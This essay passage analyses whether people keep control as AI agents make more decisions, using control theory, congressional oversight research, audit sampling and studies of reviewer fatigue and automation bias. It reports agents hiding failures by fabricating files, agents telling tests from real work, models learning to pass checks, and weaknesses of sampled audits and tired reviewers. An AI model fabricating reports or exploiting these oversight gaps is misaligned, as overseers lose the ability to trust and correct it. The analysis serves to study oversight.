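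An office with 1,000 quantities that correct themselves and three that drift, with growth factors of 1.1, 1.5 and 2 a step, would need about 1.7 bits of feedback a step, whether its machines made a hundred decisions a step or a million. The requirement would be larger if the office instead had 1,000 software agents, each bringing a separate quantity that drifts by 10% a step and that only people can correct. People would then have to supply about 138 bits a step, and more with every agent the office added.

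This explains much of the disagreement over the ratio. If new machines mostly counter existing drift, as a thermostat does, people can safely give less input per decision. But if new machines add drift of their own, people have to give more input as the number of machines rises.

These numbers hold for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes. *Invariance Properties* notes that the same minimum applies to a linear system whether the goal is to hold it at a point, keep it inside a region or bring it back from anywhere. In nonlinear systems, these are different problems. Offices and economies are not linear, so the theorem can help identify which of their features matter, but it can't be used to calculate a bit rate for running one.

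### Acting without looking

Some actions work without any feedback. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure a controller's success by how much it reduces a system's entropy, meaning the uncertainty about its state in bits. They prove that:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

ΔH_closed is the reduction in uncertainty a controller achieves by using feedback. ΔH_open is the largest reduction it could achieve without observing the system, and I(X;C) is the information it has gathered about the system's state. Each bit it gathers can therefore remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond ΔH_open.

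Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, so its state has one bit of entropy. A controller can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller acts without looking, the switch is still equally likely to be on or off. If it looks first and flips the switch only when it is off, the switch always ends up on, so one bit of information has removed one bit of uncertainty. But if the controller has a button that turns the switch on whatever its position, it can do the same without looking.

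In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd compare controlling a system without observing it to using a throttle or a hand brake. They classify actions by their effect on the system's possible states. Flipping a switch keeps different states distinct, so uncertainty about the state stays the same. A button that sends several starting states to one result reduces uncertainty, while an unreliable action can increase it by sending one state to several results.

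To its owner, a thermostat works like the button. If a room is equally likely to be at any of 32 temperatures, its temperature has five bits of entropy. She sets the dial to 20 degrees, and the room ends up close to 20 degrees without her checking a thermometer. The bound still applies to the heating system, because the thermostat has to measure the temperature. People can stop measuring if something else measures for them and responds to the result in the way they want.

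In a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow quickly, there may be no such button. Every available action may spread the possible states further apart. Touchette and Lloyd find that a controller must then gather at least as many bits of information at each step as the spreading adds in uncertainty. If the uncertainty doubles every step, the minimum is one bit per step, which matches the data-rate theorem for a growth factor of 2.

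Their measure doesn't fully capture human control. Low entropy is necessary for control, as Touchette and Lloyd recognise, but it isn't sufficient. A heater jammed at full power keeps a room's temperature very predictable but much too high. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) mentions that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis from entropy to a broad class of cost functions, which could include the squared distance from the temperature the owner wants.

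The information term also counts only information that affects the controller's choice. The central bank's committee can express at most 2.3 bits in each decision, so I(X;C) cannot exceed 2.3 bits for any one meeting, although the members may have read millions of bits before deciding. The bound therefore does not measure how much work it takes to find the relevant information.

### Bits that come late or go missing

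Sahai and Mitter show that even a channel with infinite capacity may not be good enough for control. In their example, the growth factor is again 1.5. At each step, the channel sends the controller the exact value of x, but half of these messages get lost at random. When a message arrives, the controller cancels the whole deviation.

Runs of lost messages cause the trouble. Ten losses in a row happen only about once in 1,000 times, but they multiply a deviation by about 58. Each further loss makes the run half as likely, while multiplying the deviation by 1.5 and its square by 2.25. Half of 2.25 is more than 1, so rare long runs dominate the average squared deviation, which grows without limit. The average size of the deviation stays bounded because half of 1.5 is less than 1.

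So whether this link is good enough depends on how much people mind a rare but enormous failure. Sahai and Mitter account for this with anytime capacity, the rate at which a channel can carry messages whose errors become steadily less likely the longer the receiver waits. To keep the average squared deviation bounded when the growth factor is 1.5, the chance of an uncorrected error must fall by a factor of more than 2.25 with each step of waiting, but on the link that loses half its messages it falls by a factor of only 2.

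A human supervisor who reads everything on half of all days and nothing on the others might have a high average rate of input. But if what she oversees gets worse quickly when she is away, a supervisor who reads less but does so every day could do better.

By contrast, Sahai and Mitter find that the system remains stable when every correction arrives a known number of steps late, though its deviations can become larger. Their guaranteed limit on these deviations grows by a factor of a for each step of delay, so a ten-step delay multiplies it by about 2.6 when a is 1.1 and by about 58 when a is 1.5.

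This result is less reassuring for a real car than for the model. In the model, x can become very large and still return to zero, and the controller can apply a correction of any size. Wiener's driver has brakes of limited strength, and she can't undo a collision. If a deviation does permanent harm beyond some point, people need feedback fast enough to keep x well below that point.

Sahai and Mitter also compare steering a process with watching it. They imagine a good controller keeping x within bounds while an outsider tries to follow x over the link that loses half its messages. The outsider does reasonably well because a mistaken estimate doesn't affect what x does next, whereas a controller's mistake carries over into the next step and grows. A link that is good enough for a dashboard may therefore be too poor for the person who has to take over. She may not be able to tell this from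 the dashboard, since a process can look calm because a controller is constantly correcting it.

### How much people need to supply

Machines can do much of this work themselves. Suppose a deviation would grow by 10% a step, and an automatic regulator removes 30% of the deviation present at the start of each step. The growth factor falls from 1.1 to 0.8, so deviations shrink and the system stays stable without human feedback. People then only have to deal with what the regulator gets wrong or fails to detect.

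How much input people must supply depends first on how fast outcomes drift from what they want, even after the machines' corrections. For a thermostat, most of that drift comes from the weather, which isn't affected by how often the thermostat switches the heater, so doubling the number of decisions leaves the drift per day unchanged.

Agents that build on their own earlier work may be different. If each decision makes an existing error 0.1% larger, and only people can correct the error, then 1,000 decisions a day require about 1.4 bits of human feedback a day, and 10,000 require about 14. As in the earlier correction model, the ratio itself has a minimum, here about 0.0014 bits per decision, and people will lose control if it stays below that level.

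People must also tell the machines when they want something new. Suppose the thermostat's owner has two chances a day to change the dial. If she leaves it alone 95% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 31 steps at random, each choice carries about 0.5 bits. That is about 1 bit a day, compared with 10 for an owner who picks from all 32 steps at random each time. She supplies a tenth as much input because she is usually content with the temperature, but her dial must still accept five bits when she changes the setting.

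An owner who can no longer move the dial would also supply fewer bits, so her record might look much the same as the contented owner's, at least until she wants a different temperature.

### Where the thermostat comparison fails

Amplification applies to mistakes too. If the owner sets the dial to 12 degrees when she meant 21, the thermostat will make 8,640 decisions a day that keep her cold. If one dial controls all 2,000 of Ashby's rooms, everyone in them will be cold. Turning the dial again corrects the mistake, as long as someone notices it. A thermostat's owner can feel the temperature within the hour, but many wrong goals take much longer to detect, and Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators among the ways a control loop can fail.

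A goal can also be wrong in a way that is hard to see from the results. Ashby notes that people have to define a good year separately from a good minute. They might require that a water bath never fail badly, or that its average deviation stay below half a degree. Suppose a householder uses the second standard for her heating, and one winter night the house is 20 degrees too cold for ten hours. This adds only about 0.02 degrees to the average deviation for the year, so the heating easily meets its target even though the pipes have frozen.

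A faulty sensor is worse, because it can mislead both the machine and its owner. If the thermostat reads 3 degrees too high, it will hold the room at 17 degrees while the display shows 20. If its reading sticks at 18 when the dial is at 20, the heater will never switch off. In both cases the thermostat still makes 8,640 decisions a day, and the ratio of human input to machine decisions does not change. Touchette and Lloyd's measure would change if the sensor stuck, since a reading that never varies contains no information about the room. But nobody could detect the fault from the reading alone, and scheduled checks like those in Kostina and colleagues' scheme would not help if they used the same sensor. The owner needs another thermometer, or has to notice that the room feels too warm or too cold.

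Finally, people want things that the sensor does not measure. A householder may care about fresh air as well as warmth. Suppose the thermostat gives temperature a growth factor of 0.8, while stuffiness grows by 10% a step unless someone opens a window. The thermostat does nothing about stuffiness, so she must still supply more than 0.14 bits of feedback a step to control it. If a new model saves heat by closing the vents, and stuffiness then grows by 50% a step, she must supply more than four times as much feedback, even though the temperature record looks better than before.

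An engineer could add a carbon dioxide sensor and let a machine open the vents, which would turn one more human judgement into a setpoint. Many goals can be handled this way. Chin and colleagues give the example of equipment that must work within its operating conditions 95% of the time. They contrast it with goals such as good art, or policies that voters like, which have a social side that people can often describe only in words. A machine can pursue a measurable stand-in for these goals, such as a poll result, but the stand-in may rise while what people care about gets worse. No sensor registers that difference, so a person has to notice it and start the correction.

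## Does a manager's control carry over to machine delegates?

A manager's staff can often notice for themselves when a target has stopped serving its purpose, which is one reason she can steer so many decisions with so few instructions. In a hypothetical refunds department, 100 clerks each decide 50 claims a day, and the manager gives perhaps 10 instructions, or one for every 500 claims. Most of her influence comes from choices she made weeks or years ago.

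The manager has set a goal, such as settling honest claims within two days. Her budget rules out thousands of expensive mistakes without anyone having to list them. She has also appointed the clerks. Picking one of 32 candidates takes only five bits, but the chosen clerk brings years of training and uses it to answer questions the manager never hears about. She also asks for reports of exceptions, so a $50 claim goes through without her but a $50,000 claim comes to her.

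Software agents can take written goals too, and a program can enforce a spending limit more strictly than a memo can. Appointments carry over less well, because one bad clerk mishandles at most 50 claims a day, while a firm that picks the wrong AI model for its agents may get the same mistake in all 5,000. Exception reports work if a simple rule, such as a limit on the amount, defines an exception. But the manager also relies on her clerks to bring her odd cases that no rule covers, and an agent may not recognise them as odd.

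### Patrols and alarms

The US Congress has the manager's problem on a larger scale, because its members write laws for agencies whose daily work they cannot follow. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) compared two ways of overseeing such agencies, police patrols and fire alarms. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a police patrol as active and direct but costly. Congress reads documents, commissions studies, observes work in the field and holds hearings. With fire alarms, it sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups monitor the agencies on its behalf and complain when something goes wrong.

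Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year, 20 of them bad. Inspectors who check 500 at random will find one bad decision on average. If half of the 20 victims complain, and 90 other people complain without good reason, overseers can find ten bad decisions by reading the files for those 100 complaints. But if only one victim in a hundred complains, the overseers will usually hear about none of the 20.

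Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, explain why McCubbins and Schwartz did not think Congress gave up oversight by relying on alarms. Other people do the monitoring, and officials who expect a complaint may behave better from the start. If they do, nobody complains and Congress has no reason to step in.

But the people who raise alarms have their own interests. Cameron and Gordon compare them to students, who complain about grades that are too low but not about grades that are too high. In the refunds department, customers complain when a clerk refuses an honest claim but not when she pays a dishonest one. If the firm replaced the clerks with software agents trained to minimise complaints, it might end up paying almost every claim.

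Too many alarms can also be as useless as none. A judge on a US appeals court can alert the Supreme Court to a bad ruling by dissenting from it. But according to an analysis that Cameron and Gordon discuss, a judge with extreme views may dissent so often that the Supreme Court stops paying attention. Somebody also has to respond to the alarms that deserve it. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that good procedures reduce but don't eliminate the need for legislators to intervene, and that the procedures sometimes depend on intervention to work.

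Oversight that relies on complaints ("fire alarms") may suit machine decisions better than routine inspection ("patrols"), because the number of people affected often rises with the number of decisions. A firm whose agents decide a million claims has up to a million customers who might complain. When agents deal only with other agents, there are no customers to complain, so mistakes can go unreported until they affect a person.

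The threat of a complaint may deter an official who worries about her career. A software agent has no career, so the threat has to influence the firm that runs the agent or the developer that can retrain it. Either may take weeks to act, and the agent continues to decide claims in the meantime.

### What a quiet record shows

Scholars have long disagreed about whether legislators keep control over decisions they delegate to officials. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) describe one camp that equates delegation with abdication, because officials know more than legislators and can use this knowledge to mislead them. Another camp points to the extensive use of oversight and assumes that it is enough to maintain control.

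In the early 1980s, critics argued that US regulatory agencies had escaped control. They noted that Congress rarely held hearings about the agencies, barely examined their budgets and appointments, and often knew little about their work. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, replied that an agency under firm control would look much the same. Congress could reward obedient agencies with money, influence appointments before the official hearing, and have its staff monitor agencies informally. It could save public investigations, the "club behind the door", for agencies that got out of hand, and it would need to use them less often if the threat worked well.

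Rare intervention therefore fits both perfect control and no control at all. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows what this does to an argument from a low ratio of human input to machine decisions:

odds of control after = odds of control before × P(low ratio | control) / P(low ratio | no control)

Whether a low ratio of human input to machine decisions is evidence of control depends on how likely a low ratio is when people have control and when they don't. If the chance is 90% in both cases, a low ratio provides no evidence either way. If it is 90% with control and 60% without, a low ratio makes control more likely, because people who had lost control would sometimes be intervening frantically. If the percentages are reversed, a low ratio makes control less likely. Nobody has measured these probabilities for software agents, so we can't tell from a low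 ratio alone whether control is more or less likely.

Suppose two managers each have agents that make 1,000 decisions, and each manager overturns two. The first manager catches the only two decisions that need correcting, while the second misses 48 of the 50 that do. Both have a ratio of 0.002 if we count only these corrections as human input.

Weingast and Moran studied the Federal Trade Commission for evidence that could distinguish between the two theories. The commission polices unfair business practices and had become a standard example of a runaway agency. In 1979, senators publicly attacked it for overreaching, and Congress soon halted its attempt to restrict advertising aimed at children. Yet as late as 1977, Congress had criticized the commission for moving too slowly.

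On their account, the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the commission had changed. Only two of its six members in 1977 had served on it the year before. Weingast and Moran measured senators' preferences with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group. These ratings correctly predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on the commission's affairs. Between 1977 and 1979, the subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. The commission was still conducting many proceedings that the old subcommittee had favoured.

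Weingast and Moran also compared the subcommittee's ratings with the commission's cases from 1964 to 1976. When the ratings were higher, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law that protects small businesses. They took this as evidence that the subcommittee had substantial influence, even though it seldom intervened in public.

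The pattern is better evidence than a count of hearings because it connects what the overseers wanted with what the agency did. But it covers only one agency, and a change in public opinion could have influenced both the senators and the commission. The political scientist Terry Moe criticized these studies. According to student notes in adambrown.info's *Moe*, he objected that such theories show how Congress could control agencies but give no reason to expect that it does. Ban and Hill's *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* describes the debate over how much influence oversight provides as ongoing.

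Weingast and Moran did not think the commission's obedience meant that Congress as a whole was in charge. They saw the real problem as a subcommittee whose preferences can be quite different from those of the rest of Congress. Giving Congress more tools could make the problem worse if the same few members used them.

A manager of software agents can run a cleaner test by changing the refund limit for a randomly chosen half of them and seeing whether their payments change. If they do, she has some control over payments, even if she changes the limit only once a year. If they don't, she lacks that control, no matter how many individual claims she approves.

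### What survives a chain of command

A new instruction may take effect even though it changed as it passed down the hierarchy. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed stories and pictures along a chain. In one, 18 people redrew a picture of an owl in turn, each copying the previous person's version, and the last picture was recognisably a cat.

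In the simplest version of Williamson's model, every level carries out the same fraction, α, of what it receives. After k handovers, the fraction of the original intention that survives is:

A = α^k

| Fraction carried out at each handover | After 5 handovers | After 20 handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The model assumes that losses accumulate and that nobody lower down corrects what was garbled higher up. Williamson expected some loss even when superiors and subordinates want the same things, and more when they don't. As a firm grows, the manager at the top also has to give up detail for breadth, because she can take in only so much information.

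A manager can lose a larger fraction of control and still achieve more. If everyone above the shop floor manages ten people, four handovers reach 10,000 workers and five reach 100,000. With α at 0.9, adding the extra level lowers the surviving fraction from 0.66 to 0.59, but raises the amount of work that serves the top manager's intentions from the equivalent of about 6,600 fully obedient workers to about 59,000. Williamson used the loss to explain why firms stop growing, because beyond some number of levels, adding another costs more than it brings in.

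Few human organisations need twenty handovers. If each manager had ten people under them, twenty handovers would reach far more workers than there are people on Earth. The simulations in *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* cover organisations with 3 to 11 levels. Software agents can form much longer chains, because one agent can pass part of a task to another, which passes part of that to a third, and there could be twenty handovers in an afternoon. How much this matters depends on how much of the intention each handover preserves. If each preserved 0.999 of it instead of 0.9, about 98% would survive all twenty.

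Feedback can repair much of the loss. Suppose the top manager can see which of her intentions went missing and sends them down the chain again, with the same losses as before. With five handovers at 0.9, the fraction carried out rises from 59% to 83% after the second attempt and 93% after the third. With twenty handovers, she would need 18 attempts to get above 90%. Repairing the loss where it arises would be quicker. If each superior caught and corrected half of what her subordinate missed, α would rise from 0.9 to 0.95, giving the results in the middle row of the table.

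To find out what went missing, however, the manager needs information that the chain has not distorted in the same way. She may learn more from a visit to the shop floor or a letter from a customer than from a summary that has passed through five managers. A firm with long chains of agents needs an equivalent, such as a person who compares finished work with the original request.

Calvo et al. showed that loss of control between levels does not limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when they are being monitored, but may limit it if they can. Even if a firm records everything its software agents do, agents that can tell a test from real work are in the same position as employees who know when they are being monitored.

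### The right to decide and the power to decide

A manager may lose control even when her subordinates receive every instruction correctly, because she does not know enough to give the right one. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over many matters that top executives decide in practice, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

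Their model has a principal, such as a manager, and an agent who works for her. They can carry out at most one of several projects. Some projects are so bad that a person who knows nothing about them would rather do nothing than pick one at random. The manager has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the agent has probability e. Each can raise that probability by putting in more effort.

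If the manager is informed, she picks the project she likes best, which brings a profit of B. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite. This brings her an average profit of αB, where α now measures how well his preferences fit hers. She approves it because it beats doing nothing. If neither is informed, they do nothing. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she can therefore expect a profit of:

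E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

An overloaded manager has less time to learn about each project, so E falls. The agent then has more reason to investigate, because she is less likely to overrule him, and e rises. The following numbers are hypothetical, with B set at 100:

| | Manager with time (E = 0.5, e = 0.6) | Overloaded manager (E = 0.05, e = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| She picks her favourite project | 50% | 5% |
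| She approves the agent's favourite | 30% | 76% |
| Nothing happens | 20% | 19% |
| Expected profit if α = 0.8 | 74 | 66 |
| Expected profit if α = 0.2 | 56 | 20 |

For every 100 decisions, the manager with time authorises 80 projects and the overloaded manager authorises 81. Human input, measured by approvals, has hardly changed, but in most cases real authority has passed from the manager to the agent. How much this matters to her depends largely on how closely the agent's preferences match hers. Overload costs her about a tenth of her profit when the match is good and almost two thirds when it is poor.

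Aghion and Tirole don't treat all loss of control as a failure. They find that, in a sense, even the best-designed organisations always have overloaded managers, because subordinates take more initiative when a busy superior leaves them alone. A superior can also build a reputation for intervening only in important matters, which gives her subordinates room to act on the rest.

This benefit may not carry over to software. A clerk may stop looking for good ideas if his boss keeps rejecting them, but a software agent will presumably keep searching as hard as its instructions require. Suppose e is 0.8 whether or not the manager is busy. With α at 0.8, a manager who isn't busy could then expect a profit of 82, so overload would cost her 16 instead of 8. She may still gain overall if the agents are cheap or very good at finding projects, but losing authority no longer gets her extra effort from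 them.

The manager may also have less influence over α. Aghion and Tirole suggest that employers can bring subordinates' preferences closer to their own through recruitment, training, career paths and rules. A firm that rents an AI model can write rules for it, but the developer has done most of the training.

Adding human overseers won't necessarily return authority to people. Aghion and Tirole expect intervention to become harder when several superiors must agree on it. Clinton et al. (2014) studied US agencies when Congress and the president were from opposing parties, and found that Congress had less influence relative to the president when more of its committees took part in oversight. More committees could easily produce more letters, meetings and hearings, which would raise the count of human input while the legislators who supply it lost influence.

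### From one manager to everyone

The manager's case suggests that one person can keep control with very little input, provided that her delegates understand her, share enough of her aims and leave her a way to find out when they don't. But in a human firm, the delegates are people, so their judgement is also human input, which we miss if we count only the manager's instructions.

Suppose the refunds department replaces its 100 clerks with software agents. The manager still gives 10 instructions a day, and the department still decides 5,000 claims. If the agents follow her wishes as well as the clerks did, she has as much control as before. But her 10 instructions are now the only human input, so the ratio of human input to machine decisions is 10 to 5,000, or 0.002. When the clerks decided the claims, the ratio was undefined because machines made no decisions.

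Whether those lost human decisions matter depends on how much discretion the clerks had. A clerk who applied a checklist gave up little influence when a machine took it over. Some clerks may also have used their discretion badly, by favouring friends or mistreating customers they disliked. But clerks can object to an order, question it or tell someone outside the firm.

If the manager told 100 clerks to reject valid claims, and each had an independent 5% chance of reporting her, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. With ten clerks left, it is about 40%. If the firm instead used 100 copies of one agent that also had a 5% chance of reporting her, and the copies all responded alike, the chance would be only 5%. This would give the manager more control over the department and remove a safeguard for everyone who depended on an honest clerk.

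Kulveit and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to whole societies. They argue that people keep economies and states working in their interests through explicit and implicit influence. Explicit influence comes from deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. People also have implicit influence because institutions need them to function. A firm needs workers and customers, and even a dictator needs people to staff his security services. Governments also need taxpayers, administrators and soldiers, and they rely on most citizens to obey the law without constant coercion.

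The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive partly because they depended on their citizens. A state that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to fund schools and extend political rights. If machines did the work and the fighting, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies' profits and would have less to lose by ignoring its citizens. Replacing workers could also weaken their explicit influence, since a strike has little force when nobody needs the strikers' work.

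People could be disempowered even if every machine obeyed its owner. Each firm might automate because its rivals had done so, and a manager who preferred human staff might go out of business. A manager who did automate would control her own agents but could not choose whether the economy continued to need people. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues don't think that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is enough to prevent disempowerment.

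However, their own figures show why the ratio is a poor measure of this dependence. They report that workers' share of US national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century. During that time, telephone exchanges, thermostats and computers enormously increased the number of machine decisions, so the ratio must have fallen a long way while workers' share barely changed. A falling ratio would be more worrying if that share fell with it, though people could still receive income as owners of the machines or through redistribution.

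The participation argument is also open to dispute, because being needed has often protected people only weakly. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states that depended on people have still seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They reply that such systems at least left people some influence and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. But if people are protected mainly by explicit influence, such as voting, they could lose their place in production and keep their power. Retired people in democracies do little paid work, yet they still receive pensions and win elections. This example is only suggestive, because retirees live among workers whose taxes help pay those pensions.

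In work from the 1990s that Cameron and Gordon quote, the political scientist Douglas Arnold argued that inattentive citizens do control legislators, which suggests that explicit influence can survive with very little participation. Most voters never study a voting record, but rival candidates do, looking for anything that might anger the public. Legislators avoid unpopular votes because they expect a rival to expose them. This mechanism requires people to have votes and rivals to have a reason to inform them, but it doesn't require voters to have jobs.

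Arnold wrote about elections long before Kulveit and colleagues made their argument, so he did not consider a state that could run without its citizens. Such a state might more easily ignore an election result or stop holding elections. Cameron and Gordon add a condition that could fail sooner. A challenger's alarm can be very informative only if voters can verify it with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can call it fake, and voters will often disregard it even when it is true.

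## Can people still check what the machines decided?

If people only want to know how often the machines go wrong, they can check a small random sample of decisions. If an auditor draws 299 decisions at random and finds them all sound, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all the decisions are bad. The total number of decisions, whether a hundred thousand or a billion, makes almost no difference.

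### Why 299 checks can be enough

If a share p of all decisions is bad, a randomly drawn decision is sound with probability 1 − p. The chance that n draws are all sound is:

(1 − p)^n

When p is 1%, this chance is just over 5% for 298 draws and just under 5% for 299. Here, "95% confidence" means only that if 1% or more of the decisions were bad, a run of 299 sound ones would occur less than one time in 20. A firm that repeated the audit every week on a system with an error rate of exactly 1% would still get two or three clean results a year.

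The formula leaves out the total number of decisions because the chance of drawing a bad decision does not depend on it. The total matters only when the sample is a noticeable fraction of it, and then the auditor needs fewer checks, about 258 for 1,000 decisions.

If we count each check as one human input, 299 checks on 100,000 decisions give a ratio of about 0.003. With 299 checks on a billion decisions, the ratio is 10,000 times lower, but the auditor learns just as much about the error rate.

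If a sample of 299 decisions contains even one bad one, the auditor can't rule out an error rate of 1%. To allow for one bad decision, the auditor would have to plan for 473 draws from the start. Even a fairly good system, with one bad decision in 1,000, would fail the 299-draw test about a quarter of the time.

### What a small sample leaves out

One per cent of a billion is ten million, so a clean sample of 299 is compatible with almost ten million bad decisions. Ruling out rarer errors takes far more work. The last column below assumes a working year of 2,000 hours and 200 seconds per check, the time a person would need to read one action in the hypothetical office with 50 agents.

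| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Bad decisions at that rate, in a billion | Working time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 million | 17 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 million | 1 month |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 1,000 | 83 years |

The first row may be good enough for a spam filter. But if one bad decision in a million could kill someone, random checks by people can't be the only safeguard.

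Sampling also finds very few of the bad decisions, even though it can estimate how many there are. If 0.5% of a billion decisions are bad, a random sample of 299 will turn up one or two of the five million bad ones. Finding those can still be useful if the bad decisions share a cause that one correction can remove.

An auditor can learn more from the same effort by sampling the decisions that matter most. If 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, as Anthropic's data suggested, a sample of 299 from all actions will include only two or three of them. She would learn much more about serious harm by drawing all 299 from the irreversible actions, though someone must first sort the actions correctly.

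### When a clean sample misleads

The calculation assumes that the auditor picks the sample herself. If agents send her only the decisions they rate as uncertain, she will never see the mistakes they were confident about. An incomplete log can also hide mistakes. If it covers 95% of decisions and every bad one is in the missing 5%, she could read the entire log without finding an error.

Agents' own reports are a poor substitute for a log. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents hid failures by fabricating files or giving unsupported results. An auditor who reads only such reports could miss these failures, so the paper suggests comparing the reports with the raw logs.

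She must also recognise a bad decision when she sees one. If she spots only a share s of the bad decisions she checks, the chance of an apparently clean sample rises to (1 − s × p)^n. If she spots half, she needs 598 checks instead of 299. If she can't recognise a kind of error at all, no number of checks will rule it out. For example, a refused loan may look reasonable to anyone who doesn't know that the software misread the applicant's income.

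The draws also have to be independent of one another. Suppose 10 of a firm's 1,000 agents get everything wrong and the others get everything right. An auditor who draws 299 decisions at random from the whole firm has a 95% chance of catching at least one bad decision. If she takes the more convenient route of picking 10 agents and reading 30 decisions from each, 300 in all, she has about a 90% chance of missing every faulty agent.

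A firm that needs three million checks will be tempted to have another AI model do them. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but as much as 10% if they tend to miss the same ones. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, warns that AI judges' errors can correlate with those of the systems they evaluate.

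Finally, the machines must behave the same way whether or not anyone checks them. The auditor can partly ensure this by drawing her sample from decisions that have already taken effect, without announcing which ones she will read. But her result covers only the software that made those decisions, so she has to repeat the audit if the firm installs a new model.

Training can also undermine an audit. If developers reward a model for passing checks, it may get better at passing them without making better decisions. Reid and colleagues therefore advise firms not to use scores from safety monitors in training.

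### Reviewers who stop reviewing

An auditor who spends two days on 299 files has time to think about each one, but a supervisor who answers 100 requests an hour has 36 seconds for each, with the next already waiting.

People who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Users of agents are particularly exposed because they want the agent to finish their task but are also supposed to notice when it shouldn't continue. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", since long spells of passive approval wear down attention and eventually skill.

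Their position paper draws on earlier studies of automation and on developers' accounts of their own boredom. It does not establish how quickly attention fades when people supervise agents. But companies that sell agents see the same problem. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. The document also describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attackers exploiting this fatigue, by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

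Reid and colleagues use the term oversight saturation for the point at which agents act faster and on a larger scale than their overseers can follow. Reviewers start to trust the output too readily and decide by reflex, and some stop engaging altogether. This can go on for a long time before a serious failure gets through, and nobody has an obvious reason to worry until then because the approvals still arrive on schedule.

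A hypothetical supervisor shows why the number of approvals can be misleading. Suppose 2% of the requests she receives are bad, and she catches a smaller share of them as she speeds up:

| Requests answered in an hour | Seconds for each | Share of bad requests caught | Caught in an hour | Missed in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 90% | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 36 | 30% | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 400 | 9 | 2% | 0.16 | 7.84 |

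If agents take 1,000 actions an hour and a reviewer goes from answering 100 requests an hour to 400, the ratio of human input to machine decisions rises from 0.1 to 0.4, yet she catches only about a quarter as many bad requests as before. These figures are invented, but the pattern will appear wherever attention to each request falls faster than the number of answers rises.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the firm should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. It can also let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions.

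Reviewer fatigue may also affect how later models behave. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which a tired reviewer approves a fluent but shallow plan, developers treat her approval as evidence of success when they train the next model, and that model produces more plans that are easy to approve. They present this as a risk rather than something they have observed. It would be hard to detect from approval rates, which would go up.

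In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) agree with Naito that people check less carefully as machines prove useful. Drawing on a literature review and 14 expert interviews, they add that operators lose track of what the agents have done and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. An investigator looking for this kind of loss of control would need to watch the operators as well as the agents.

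### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on how people review AI suggestions, with 2,784 participants recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

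Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all correct or all incorrect, to test whether first impressions mattered. They scored only the other seven, four of which were incorrect. They also varied whether participants who rejected a figure had to supply the correct one, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus.

Participants judged 68% of the seven suggestions correctly if they had to supply corrections and 66% if they didn't. Someone who called every suggestion wrong without looking would have scored 57%.

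People caught some kinds of error much more often than others. They caught 82% of misspelt figures, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. An auditor who caught 31% of bad decisions would need 965 clean checks to rule out an error rate of 1%, compared with 299 for an auditor who caught them all.

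The extra work of supplying a correct figure made people reject fewer suggestions. They missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't fall. Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

All the participants saw AI suggestions, so the experiment can't show how well they would have done alone. Some of the errors may have been too hard for them. Beck and colleagues think the difficulty of the task, rather than a lack of effort, may explain why the bonus didn't help.

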